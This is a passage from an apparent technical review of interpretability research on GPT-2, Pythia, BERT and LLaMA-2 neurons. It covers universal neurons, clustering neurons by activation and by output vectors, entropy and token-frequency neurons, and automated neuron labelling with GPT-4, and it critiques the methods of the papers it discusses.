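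so that one only has to keep running sums while the text streams past. The largest of these is a table of Σxy for every pair of neurons, at about 39 gigabytes. The same sums would give the correlations between neurons within one model, which is what one needs for ordinary clustering.

In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed the threshold, or 1.27% (Gurnee and colleagues report 1.23%). The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but leave the question open. Size can't fully explain the differences, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. The two models differ in their training data, how they handle position and their use of dropout, any of which could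 matter.

The set-up limited what the search could find. Gurnee and colleagues left out newline tokens, so they would have missed a neuron that fires only on newlines. They cut the text into stretches of 512 tokens, although GPT-2 can read 1,024, so they could not detect anything specific to the later positions. The search also found the best match for each neuron separately, so several neurons in model a could match the same neuron in model b, and the 1,253 universal neurons therefore do not all have different functions.

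A high correlation also doesn't prove that a neuron has only one meaning. Suppose French text and mentions of dice are equally rare, and a neuron in model a fires equally strongly on both, while a neuron in model b fires only on French. Their correlation is about 1/√2, or 0.71. With a baseline below 0.2, the polysemantic neuron would still count as universal. Gurnee and colleagues have some indirect evidence that most universal neurons are more specific than this. These neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally fire very strongly, as expected of a detector for one specific thing. The inputs to the other neurons usually follow a distribution close to a bell curve.

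The remaining 96 to 99% of neurons may still be meaningful. A model may spread a feature over twenty neurons in one training run and a different twenty in another, so no single pair would correlate well. Gurnee and colleagues take the low share as more evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does.

### What the universal neurons respond to

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them. Each test is a yes-or-no label for every token, such as "contains a digit" or "is all capitals", and the score is the share of the neuron's variance that disappears once one knows the label:

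`score = 1 − [ (1 − β) σ²(a | no) + β σ²(a | yes) ] / σ²(a)`

Here β is the fraction of tokens with the label, and σ²(a | yes) is the variance of the activation on those tokens. A neuron scores 1 if its activation has one fixed value on labelled tokens and another on all the rest.

The score penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow. For example, a neuron might have activation 1 on the token "7", which makes up 0.1% of a text, and 0 elsewhere. The label "is the token 7" then scores 1, but "contains a digit", if that covers 2% of the tokens, scores only about 0.05. For a neuron that fires on every digit, the label "is the token 7" scores the same 0.05. The score is therefore a stricter test than reading a neuron's top 20 examples, which might all be sevens for both neurons, but it can only find labels that somebody thought to include.

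These are the families that Gurnee and colleagues describe, counting layers from 0:

| Family | Fires on | Example | Usual layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | The token "an" | 0–1 |
| Alphabet | A single letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it | The letter B | As for unigram neurons, of which they are a subclass |
| Previous token | A property of the token before the current one | The previous token contains a comma | 4–6 |
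| Position | Particular positions in the text, whatever the words | Activity that changes with distance from the start | 0–2 |
| Syntax | A grammatical property | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Spread through the model |
| Semantic | A topic, place or kind of text | Places in Canada; medical abstracts | No pattern given |

Unigram neurons are the most common kind. The embedding already identifies the token, but Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the early neurons add details that the embedding has no room for. GPT-2 has up to four tokens for a common word like "on", depending on capitalisation and whether a space precedes it, and a token like "an" can be a whole word, the start of "anagram" or the middle of "gigantism". Some unigram neurons respond to all of these variants and uses, and others to only some. Gurnee and colleagues also found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

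The researchers found the previous-token family by accident. One neuron seemed to depend only on whether the previous token contained a comma, so they reran all the unigram tests with the labels shifted by one position and found many more such neurons. For position neurons, they used a different score, the mutual information between activation and position, which also catches neurons whose activation rises and falls several times along the text.

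The semantic family matters most to anyone looking for topic clusters, but the evidence for it is the least systematic. It is harder for a script to check whether a passage is about Japan than whether a token contains a digit. Gurnee and colleagues used the Pile's own sections (medical abstracts, code and so on) and some hand-labelled topics from a simple topic model. They say that this leaves many interpretable neurons uncategorised, so the table doesn't show how common topic neurons are compared with unigram neurons.

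Neurons in these families are grouped by the kind of job they do, not by whether they fire together. A neuron for "an" and a neuron for "on" belong to the same family but never fire on the same token. For most universal neurons in the later layers, the effect on the output turned out to be more informative than when they fire.

### Near-duplicate neurons

Near-duplicate neurons fire together. They are common among the unigram neurons and also occur among the alphabet neurons. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-sequence marker. This surprised them because one neuron with a larger output vector could apparently have the same effect, and they offer five possible reasons for the duplication.

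- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, may reward a model for spreading a function over several neurons.
- Dropout, which randomly deletes numbers during training, may reward having spares. But these models apply it to the output of the MLP layer and not to the neurons, so this doesn't fit very well.
- Some duplicates may be left over from earlier in training.
- The duplicates may agree on a common feature and differ in rarer ones.
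- Perhaps, as with the year neurons, the duplicates average out one another's errors.

The weight decay explanation seems weak, because splitting a ReLU neuron into copies doesn't reduce the penalty. If the neuron's input weights have size p and its output weights have size q, its effect depends only on the product pq, since doubling p and halving q changes nothing. For a given product, the penalty p² + q² is lowest when p and q are equal, where it is 2pq. If two copies each contribute half the output, each has a minimum penalty of 2 × pq/2, so the total is still 2pq. This is only approximately true of GELU neurons, so splitting might reduce the penalty slightly, but I wouldn't expect that to account for dozens of copies.

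When Gurnee and colleagues compared the weights, they found very few literal duplicates, which favours the last two reasons. They didn't test which of the two is right, but one could do so by collecting the tokens on which only one neuron of a near-duplicate pair fires. If those tokens have a theme, the neurons differ in their rarer features. If the tokens look random, averaging out errors is the better explanation.

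Correlation over a corpus gives most weight to whatever makes neurons fire often and strongly, which limits how far one can trust a cluster based on firing. Two neurons could correlate at 0.9 because of the word "an" while one also handles a rare chemical name and the other a line of Latin. The cluster would be real, and its label would fit most of the time, but ablating it would also damage the model's handling of the chemical name and the Latin.

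### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the correlation search to five GPT-2 Small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25, 50 and 75% of training). They used 5 million tokens, a twentieth of the earlier corpus. The share of neurons above the 0.5 threshold rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then to 5.71%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% of Gurnee and colleagues, because here a neuron had to exceed the threshold against only one other model, rather than on average across four.

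More than 80% of the universal neurons were still universal at a later checkpoint. The share was over 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the lower-middle layers. This is far above chance, since only about one neuron in twenty is universal. These neurons therefore tend to stay universal, but they may not keep responding to the same inputs. A neuron could fire on "an" at one checkpoint and on "on" at the next and still count as persistent, provided that other models had a matching neuron both times. Correlating each neuron's activations across the two checkpoints would show whether its function had changed.

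At the first checkpoint Nandan and colleagues examined, the share of neurons that were universal was already over four-fifths of its final value. Their work therefore misses most of the process it is presented as studying, the emergence of universal neurons.

They also ablated the neurons by setting them to zero. Removing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, and those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons changed very little, and conclude that universal neurons are core components of the model.

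The control doesn't support that conclusion, and I find it hard to believe as described. The non-universal neurons make up about 94% of the total, or some 34,700 neurons. If GPT-2 Small worked almost as well without them, that would be a much bigger discovery than anything else in the paper, yet the team doesn't comment on it. Setting neurons to zero should disrupt this group even more, because many of its neurons are active on a large share of tokens, while universal neurons are mostly inactive and so normally close to zero. Perhaps the control used a smaller sample than the text suggests, or the code has an error. Somebody should rerun it before anyone relies on it.

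Even if the result holds up, the comparison would still need random groups with the same number of neurons in each layer and with similar weights and firing rates. Universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, and a large share of them are unigram neurons in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the model. Removing any group with those properties might do as much harm. Nandan and colleagues also measured only the overall change in predictions and loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether the damage is selective. They didn't test, for example, whether removing the neurons for the letter B hurts words that begin with B more than other words.

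### Finding topic neurons without a corpus

All the methods based on firing can only find what is in the text. A neuron for astronomy will look dead on a corpus with no astronomy. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, avoided this limit for the first layer of GPT-2 Small by working out from the weights which words would activate a neuron.

The first layer's neurons get their information about the surrounding text from the attention heads. The attention that a head gives to the token x_i at position i is approximately

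`attention_i = pos_i · content(x_i) / Σ_k pos_k · content(x_k)`

where pos_i depends on where the token is and content(x_i) on what it is. The awkward part is the denominator, because it depends on the whole text. But some heads spread their attention over hundreds of tokens and care little which tokens they are. For those heads the denominator is an average over many words, and like most such averages it stays roughly the same from one text to the next. Gibson picked six heads of this kind, measured their denominators once on a single "calibration text", and treated them as constants. The combined input from the six heads to neuron j then becomes a simple sum:

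`input_j ≈ Σ_i pos_i · c_j(x_i)`

Each token t has a fixed contribution c_j(t), which follows from the weights and those constants. In effect, the heads count words, giving recent ones more weight, and the neuron adds up the contributions to score the text.

To find neurons that depend on context, Gibson kept those whose 20th-largest contribution was above 5.0, a threshold he set low enough to keep at least 100 neurons. For neuron 704, the largest positive contributions come from tokens such as "British", "favour", "Labour" and "colour", and the most negative from "program", "mom", "favor" and "color". The neuron separates Commonwealth from American English and wasn't active on the calibration text.

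Gibson compared the approximate sum with the real input from the six heads on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and the approximation missed about 14% of the variance. The approximation is less accurate on text with an unusual share of very common words like "the". For a neuron that responds to religious text, it consistently underestimated the input on the Bible.

This check covers only the input from six heads. Whether the neuron fires also depends on the current token (which Gibson held fixed at "the"), the other heads and the bias. A neuron might get a large contribution from astronomical words and still stay below zero most of the time. The method also doesn't extend easily to deeper layers, or to models that encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads.

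The language model DeepSeek R1 produced most of the published labels from each neuron's top 50 tokens. It was told to leave out offensive neurons and those with too many odd fragments, so the published list is tidier than the full set. The labels can also miss patterns. DeepSeek R1 grouped neuron 704 with neuron 300 under "UK Culture and Governance", which fits "BBC" and "Labour" but doesn't capture the contrast in spelling that Gibson noticed by reading the negative end of the list.

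Neurons 300 and 704 look like another pair of near-duplicates, and neurons 28, 141 and 184 all respond to programming, with overlapping tokens. Gibson doesn't cluster the neurons, but his method gives each one a vector of 50,257 contributions, which would be a natural input for clustering. Clustering them would also take little compute, since all his experiments took under ten minutes in total on one modest GPU.

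## Grouping neurons by what they write to the output

A neuron's output vector is the same for every text, so one can group neurons by their output vectors without running the model. Unlike grouping by firing, this method puts two neurons that raise the logits of years in the same group even if one fires in footnotes and the other in obituaries.

### From an output vector to token scores

The unembedding matrix W_U has one row for each token. Multiplying it by a neuron's output vector gives the neuron's direct logit effect, a list of 50,257 numbers:

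`effect_j = W_U · w_out,j`

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix W_U, and then by the neuron's activation, gives the amount the neuron adds to each logit. The softmax turns additions into multiplications, so adding 1 to the logit of "1970" multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by e, or about 2.7. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one first subtracts the average effect over the vocabulary. The final normalisation also has a learned scale for each coordinate, which one multiplies into W_U beforehand.

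The direct effect is most reliable in the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the neuron. The output of a neuron in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small (counting from 0) passes through nine more blocks, which may amplify it, erase it or use it for something else. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. An early neuron that writes the direction for "coffee" may therefore be raising the chance that "coffee" comes next, or it may be giving later layers much the same information as the embedding of "coffee" would.

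Even in the last layer, the same activation can move the logits by different amounts, because normalisation divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, which varies from token to token. A neuron with a long output vector can also change that standard deviation, and the direct effect does not include this change.

### Concepts among the top tokens

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the tokens a neuron promotes have anything in common. They took ten random neurons from each layer of GPT-2 Small, 120 in total, and asked graduate students to look for patterns shared by at least four of the 30 tokens with the highest direct effect for each neuron. One neuron promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi", and another promotes "which", "whose" and "whom".

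On average, 37% of a neuron's top 30 tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation. For patterns of meaning alone, the figures were 24.9% and 4%. Output vectors are clearly more coherent than chance, but nearly two-thirds of their top tokens fitted no pattern. The true share that fits a pattern may be higher, because the students judged words and fragments without context. The baseline is also shaky, because it seems to rest on only about five patterns found across ten random vectors.

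A layer's summed output was harder to interpret than the individual neurons. With stop words and punctuation excluded, only 11.8% of the output's top tokens fitted a pattern. Adding neurons together therefore doesn't necessarily make their function clearer, and a cluster will be easier to label than its members only if they promote similar tokens.

Geva and colleagues checked whether normalisation changes the top tokens. On average, the lists with and without it shared 64.5% of the distinct tokens across both, or about 23 or 24 of the 30 tokens in each list. This suggests that the learned scale leaves most of the top tokens unchanged. The comparison does not test the effect of neurons that change the standard deviation of the residual stream, because dividing a vector by one number does not change the order of its tokens.

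They also tested whether MLP layers build a prediction by raising the right token or lowering its rivals. In GPT-2 Medium, they examined the ten neurons in each layer with the largest contributions, measured as activation times the length of the output vector. When the model's eventual prediction rose to first place, each of these neurons added 1.3 to its logit on average, and the strongest added 8.5. When a token lost first place, the average addition to its logit was only 0.1. They concluded that tokens usually lose first place because others overtake them, and that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens.

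The evidence for this is incomplete, because those ten neurons typically account for only about 5% of a layer's total contribution. The last two layers also didn't fit the pattern, because some of their neurons strongly lowered the logit of the leading token.

### Clusters of output vectors and LM-Debugger

To explain the most extreme contributions, Geva's team clustered the output vectors of all 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium. They measured the distance between two vectors as one minus their cosine similarity, so the distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest pair. They chose 10,000 clusters, with about ten neurons each on average, after trying four other numbers between 300 and 30,000 and inspecting the results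 by hand.

A few clusters containing 1.7% of the vectors accounted for the extreme contributions. Some are in the upper layers and promote rare tokens, while others are spread over all layers and promote common tokens such as stop words. Both kinds were active mainly on inputs of three tokens or fewer, or when the next token was easy to guess.

The team reports no comparison with random vectors for these clusters, but a rough estimate is possible. In 1,024 dimensions, cosine similarities between random vectors have a standard deviation of 1/√1,024, or about 0.03. The closest of 98,303 random neighbours would have a similarity of about 0.13, so a cluster with similarities around 0.5 would not be due to chance. Similarities around 0.15 might be, and the algorithm will produce some clusters this weak because it has to merge neurons that have no close partner.

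Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) built the clusters into an interactive tool, *LM-Debugger*. A user picks a neuron and sees a random sample of its cluster, with a word cloud of the tokens it promotes. The team made these clusters by the same approach but doesn't say how many there are. The published examples come from GPT-2 Medium, but the tool accepts any size of GPT-2.

In one example, they wanted neurons for good and bad restaurant reviews. They searched the promoted tokens for words like "superb" or "mediocre", took one neuron for each sentiment, and added others from its cluster. This gave five positive and six negative neurons, including these:

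| Layer and neuron | Sentiment | Some of the promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 13.2011 | Positive | clean, secure, flawless, graceful, calmly |
| 15.74 | Positive | superb, trustworthy, marvelous, terrific, awesome |
| 11.4 | Negative | outdated, stale, lousy, mediocre, boring |
| 18.3981 | Negative | wrong, incorrect, misleading, premature, unfair |

The members fit together, but "misleading" and "premature" aren't typical complaints about a restaurant. "Disapproval" would be a better label than "bad reviews".

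Raising these neurons to the highest activation in their layers changed how GPT-2 continued a review. After "Service in this place is", it produced "a waste of a bunch of crap" with the negative neurons and "a good place" with the positive ones. Geva and colleagues show only four such prompts, with no random neurons for comparison, and some of the altered text is barely grammatical. The example shows that these neurons can push the text in the expected direction when forced to fire strongly, but GPT-2 may not normally rely on them for reviews.

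### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues grouped neurons into three roles by how each one directly affects the logits across the whole vocabulary. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small set of related tokens and leaves the rest almost unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set. A partition neuron raises the logits of one part of the vocabulary and lowers those of the rest.

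Three statistics tell them apart. Variance measures the overall spread of the effects. Skew is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and its sign shows whether the extreme values are high or low. Kurtosis uses the fourth power in the same way and is large when a few tokens have extreme values. Idealised neurons show the pattern:

| Neuron | Effect on logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
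|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 for 1% of tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −1 for 1% of tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +1 for half the tokens, −1 for the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No pattern | Bell curve | Any | 0 | 3 |

These statistics don't measure whether the tokens are related. A neuron that raises 500 unrelated tokens has the same variance, skew and kurtosis as one that raises 500 names. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also ran their automatic token tests on the direct effects. One suppression neuron lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and one partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers have one of the three roles.

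The roles also depend on depth. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about halfway through GPT-2 Medium, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them near the very end. All five retrained versions of the model show this pattern, so it isn't an accident of one training run. To check whether it might come from GPT-2's shared matrix for embedding and unembedding, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern.

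This limits the earlier conclusion about promotion. Gurnee and colleagues propose that late MLP layers first promote candidates and then sharpen or correct the prediction by suppressing some of them. Geva's team saw strongly negative contributions in the last two layers, which fits this account.

The year neurons, which include both promoters and suppressors, suggest why a model would do both. Suppose that the prediction neurons push the probability of a year to 95% in a context where years follow only 80% of the time. Suppression neurons could correct this by lowering the logits of years by about 1.6. (These numbers are invented.)

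Gurnee and colleagues' "ensemble hypothesis" is that the year neurons average out one another's errors. If the errors of 16 neurons were independent, the error of their average would be a quarter of a single neuron's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.25, it would be more than half. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how independent the errors are, which Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure. The neurons might instead specialise, with one handling citations and another birth dates. One could test this by looking at the texts where only one of them fires.

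Gurnee and colleagues studied retrained copies of GPT-2, so their neuron numbers don't identify the same neurons in OpenAI's model. Looking up one of these neurons requires the weights of the copy it came from.

### Neurons that act on other parts of the model

For some neurons, the direct logit effect describes the wrong thing, because their main effect runs through another component.

One kind of neuron switches attention heads off. A head's attention across all positions must add up to 1, so the head always has to attend to something. But many heads can attend to the first token, which marks the beginning of the text, and take very little from it. In the median head of the retrained GPT-2 Medium, the vector from this token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If a neuron raises a head's attention to the first token from 50% to 95%, what the head takes from the other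 tokens shrinks to a tenth.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons whose output vectors would raise a given head's attention to the first token, and tested some of them. In one test, they deleted the contribution of neuron 3594 in layer 4 from the input of one head in layer 5, without changing the input to the rest of the model. The head then attended less to the first token and produced a larger output. This is direct evidence that the neuron damps the head, but they didn't test how the damping affects GPT-2's predictions. Clustering neurons by the heads they damp would give different groups from clustering them by the tokens they promote.

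*Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) describes neurons in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J that erase or preserve information. An erasure neuron's output vector points roughly opposite to its input weights. Suppose the input weights have length 1 and the output vector is −0.5 times the input weights. If the residual stream contains 4 units in the direction of the input weights, the neuron's activation is about 4 (ignoring normalisation and the bias). The neuron then adds −2 units, removing half of what was there. A preserve neuron's output vector points the same way as its input weights, so it strengthens that direction.

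Gurnee and colleagues found a related pattern that they could not explain. Almost all the neurons that fire very often have input and output weights in nearly opposite directions, and most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the model. Someone who labelled such a neuron from its direct logit effect might call it a suppression neuron when its function is to remove information that later layers don't need.

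### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues noticed another kind of neuron because it had large weights but seemed to do almost nothing. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron with a long output vector should be doing something useful. Neuron 945 in the last layer of their GPT-2 Medium has the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varies less across the vocabulary than that of any other neuron.

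The explanation is the final normalisation:

1. The neuron fires and adds a long vector to the residual stream, in a direction that hardly affects the logits.
2. This raises the standard deviation of the residual stream.
3. The normalisation divides the whole stream by the larger standard deviation, including the part that does affect the logits.
4. All the differences between logits shrink by about the same factor.
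5. The softmax gives a flatter distribution, while the order of the tokens stays the same.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms the formula is H = −Σ p ln p, and the unit is the nat. Suppose that there are only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 0, and that the neuron halves them:

| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | Loss if the first token is right | Loss if the third token is right |
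|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 4.14 |
| After | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 2.41 |

The model still prefers the first token but is less confident. This raises its loss slightly when it is right and lowers it much more when it is badly wrong. Halving the logits requires doubling the standard deviation, so a vector perpendicular to the rest of the stream would need to be √3 times as long as the rest. A single neuron will usually have a smaller effect.

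Gurnee and colleagues tested the explanation by fixing the neuron at different activations and comparing it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. At higher activations, the standard deviation and the entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron in the previous layer with an almost opposite output vector (cosine similarity −0.886), and raising its activation lowered the entropy.

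Forcing a neuron to a high value doesn't show how the model uses it, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They also saw cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, possibly because the residual stream sometimes already has a component opposite to the neuron's output. The output then first cancels that component, which reduces the stream's norm.

### Tests in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA-2 7B

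*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, examines how entropy neurons work on ordinary text. Gurnee was also on the team, so the work is a careful extension but not an independent replication. The team started with six neurons in the last layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small that have long output vectors and an unusually even effect on the logits.

A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix W_U shows why the logits barely move. It gives 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value that measures how much the unembedding scales it. The values drop almost to zero around the 755th direction, so the last dozen directions form an effective null space. The model can write to these directions with hardly any direct effect on the logits. All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively to this null space, whereas a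 random vector would have only about 12% of its length there (√(12/768)).

They then ablated each neuron by setting its activation to its average, and measured the average absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens. This is the total effect. They repeated the ablation with the standard deviation in the final normalisation frozen at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share that depends on normalisation is

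`1 − direct effect / total effect`

For 100 random neurons, the total and direct effects were about the same. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total, and the indirect share reached about 80%. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar share in Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, where they counted the 40 weakest of 4,096 directions as the null space. Ablating that model's entropy neurons changed the entropy but rarely changed which token ranked first.

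The effect is weaker in Google's Gemma 2B and in the Pythia models, where the share is only 30 to 40%. Dropout may be part of the reason. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M and found that the unembedding matrix of the one trained with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so. This is consistent with GPT-2 having been trained with dropout and the standard Pythia models without it. But they compared only one pair of models, and did not compare the models' entropy neurons.

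The null space also affects how to cluster output vectors. Take two neurons with output vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 3), where the first coordinate raises the logits of years and the second lies in the null space. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so the method behind LM-Debugger would probably group them together, although one promotes years and the other suppresses them. Clustering by direct logit effects avoids this mistake, but it would sort entropy neurons by the small and perhaps meaningless effect that remains. It is safer to set aside the neurons that write mostly to the null space and then cluster the rest by their direct effects.

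### Hedging on repeated text

Among the six neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 has the clearest role. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average and measured the loss on each token. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one web text, the model confidently predicted that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", but the writer had misspelled the word. The neuron fired at "Mes" and reduced the loss.

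Repeated text is useful for studying this because the model becomes very confident on it. Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one. When they capped neuron 2378's activation at its average from the first half, the entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%. The absolute drop is smaller than the percentage suggests, because the entropy of repeated text is already low. On 1,000 natural texts with a repeated sequence of six tokens, the reduction was at most 20%.

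They also partly traced what activates the neuron. Its activation during repetition is about 9. This fell to about 4 when they switched off the strongest induction head by forcing it to attend only to the first token, but fell only to about 8 when they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text. That average contains almost no information about which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond to a general signal that the text is repeating. For this neuron and most of the others, the signal appears to pass through later components that the team didn't fully identify.

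These experiments support claims about entropy neurons that the evidence so far doesn't support for the topic clusters. Entropy neurons share a measurable property, and they affect the model's confidence much more than they affect which token it ranks first. They are not the only source of confidence, and even the six don't all act alike. Capping two of the others slightly raised the entropy on repeated text.

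### Token-frequency neurons

A model that has no idea what comes next can fall back on how common each token is in general. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move the prediction towards or away from these frequencies. They represented the frequencies as a direction in the space of logits:

`v_freq = log p_freq − mean(log p_freq)`

Adding a multiple of the direction v_freq to the logits makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely. To find the neurons that act through this direction, each neuron in the last layer was ablated twice, once normally and once with the logits' component along v_freq held constant. If the second ablation does much less damage, most of the neuron's effect comes from shifting the balance between common and rare tokens.

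The experiments mainly used Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. Several neurons in its last layer passed the test. One of them, neuron 417, brings the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. It has this effect because the model tends to give common tokens too much probability. If "the" makes up 5% of all text and the model gives it a probability of 10%, moving towards the overall frequency means making "the" less likely.

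GPT-2 Small has token-frequency neurons too, although Stolfo and colleagues had to estimate the frequencies from a public recreation of its training data. These neurons matter less in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia. Its entropy neurons have a much larger effect on how far its predictions are from the overall token frequencies. The team didn't extend this search to LLaMA-2 7B.

The rare-token clusters that Geva and colleagues found in the upper layers of GPT-2 Medium may contain token frequency neurons. They thought the neurons in these clusters might pass a finished prediction along without changing the top tokens, which would also fit entropy neurons. One could tell the two types apart by comparing each neuron's direct logit effect with v_freq and measuring how much of its output vector lies in the unembedding matrix's null space.

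## Labelling neurons and checking the labels

Geva's team named neurons after the tokens they promote, but researchers more often name a neuron after the text that activates it. They run the model on a large corpus, pick out the ten or twenty passages with the strongest activations, and write down what those passages have in common. This method is quick and probably works well for a neuron that detects the letter B. But it ignores nearly everything else the neuron does, and the name can depend on which corpus the researcher used.

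### One unit with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into this problem with BERT, a language model from Google. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a special marker at the start of the sentence. They call each of these coordinates a neuron, although they aren't MLP neurons. The sentences with the highest values of coordinate 221 depended on the dataset:

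| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences were about | Tempting label |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on Quora | The meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others | Song titles |
| Wikipedia passages | Events on a date given at the start of the sentence | Historical events |
| Novels | Characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie | Taking out objects |

Coordinate 221 was typical. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single coordinates, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. But each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this the interpretability illusion.

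The main cause seems to be geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction in one dataset are therefore similar to each other, but different from those furthest along the same direction in another dataset. The annotators also contributed, since the most eager reported almost three times as many patterns per set as the most sceptical.

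The result for random directions is the most worrying for anyone labelling neurons, because if a random direction yields a pattern just as often, finding a pattern is no evidence that the neuron represents anything. The problem may be milder in GPT-2's MLP layers, where the nonlinearity gives single neurons a special status that BERT's output coordinates lack. Some of BERT's coordinates did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of pairings between a coordinate and a common token, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily with the activation in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance.

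### GPT-4 as labeller and examiner

OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL replaced the human reader with GPT-4 and added a score for each label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used three steps, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise:

1. Explain. GPT-2 XL processes 50,000 texts. GPT-4 gets the 20 that activate the neuron most, with an activation next to each token, and writes a short explanation such as "years".
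2. Simulate. GPT-4 gets the explanation and a text without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Score. The score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations. The usual version uses five texts with top activations and five random ones.

Suppose that the label is "years", but the neuron responds only to years in the twentieth century and slightly to the word before them. All the numbers here are invented:

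| Token | The | treaty | of | 1919 | lapsed | in | 2003 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Real | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.62 because the simulation wrongly predicts a response to "2003". If the sentence ended in "silence", the same neuron and label would score 0.98. The score therefore depends on whether the texts include a case where the label fails. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) shows a real example, a GPT-2 neuron labelled "citations" whose simulated and real activations match on a biblical reference. The survey presents this as confirmation of the label, but a neuron that responds to Bible verses, or to numbers in brackets, could pass the same test.

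Correlation treats all activity alike, whether or not it matters to the model. Bills and colleagues therefore also used ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures the change in the model's predictions:

`score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)`

Here D(simulated) is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how different two probability distributions are) between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the simulated activations. D(average) is the same measure with the neuron fixed at its average activation. If the divergences are 0.004 and 0.010, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means that the model makes the same predictions with the simulated activations as with the real ones, and 0 means that the simulated activations are no better than the average. Because this score takes a lot of computation, the team mostly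 used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy.

### The scores and their limits

A later paper from the research organisation Transluce reports an average correlation of only 0.151 over GPT-2 XL's neurons. In most layers, scores close to zero were the most common. Huang, Geiger and colleagues, who audited the explanations, count about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI says most of these neurons "are not very interesting".

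Scores are lower for neurons in later layers. They also fall steeply as the explained model gets larger, possibly because larger models have more of these hard-to-explain layers. Low scores may reflect neurons too complicated for a short phrase rather than a lack of structure. Scores rose slowly as the explainer model got stronger. Asking GPT-4 to think of counter-examples and revise its explanation also raised scores, as did training the explained model with a different activation function.

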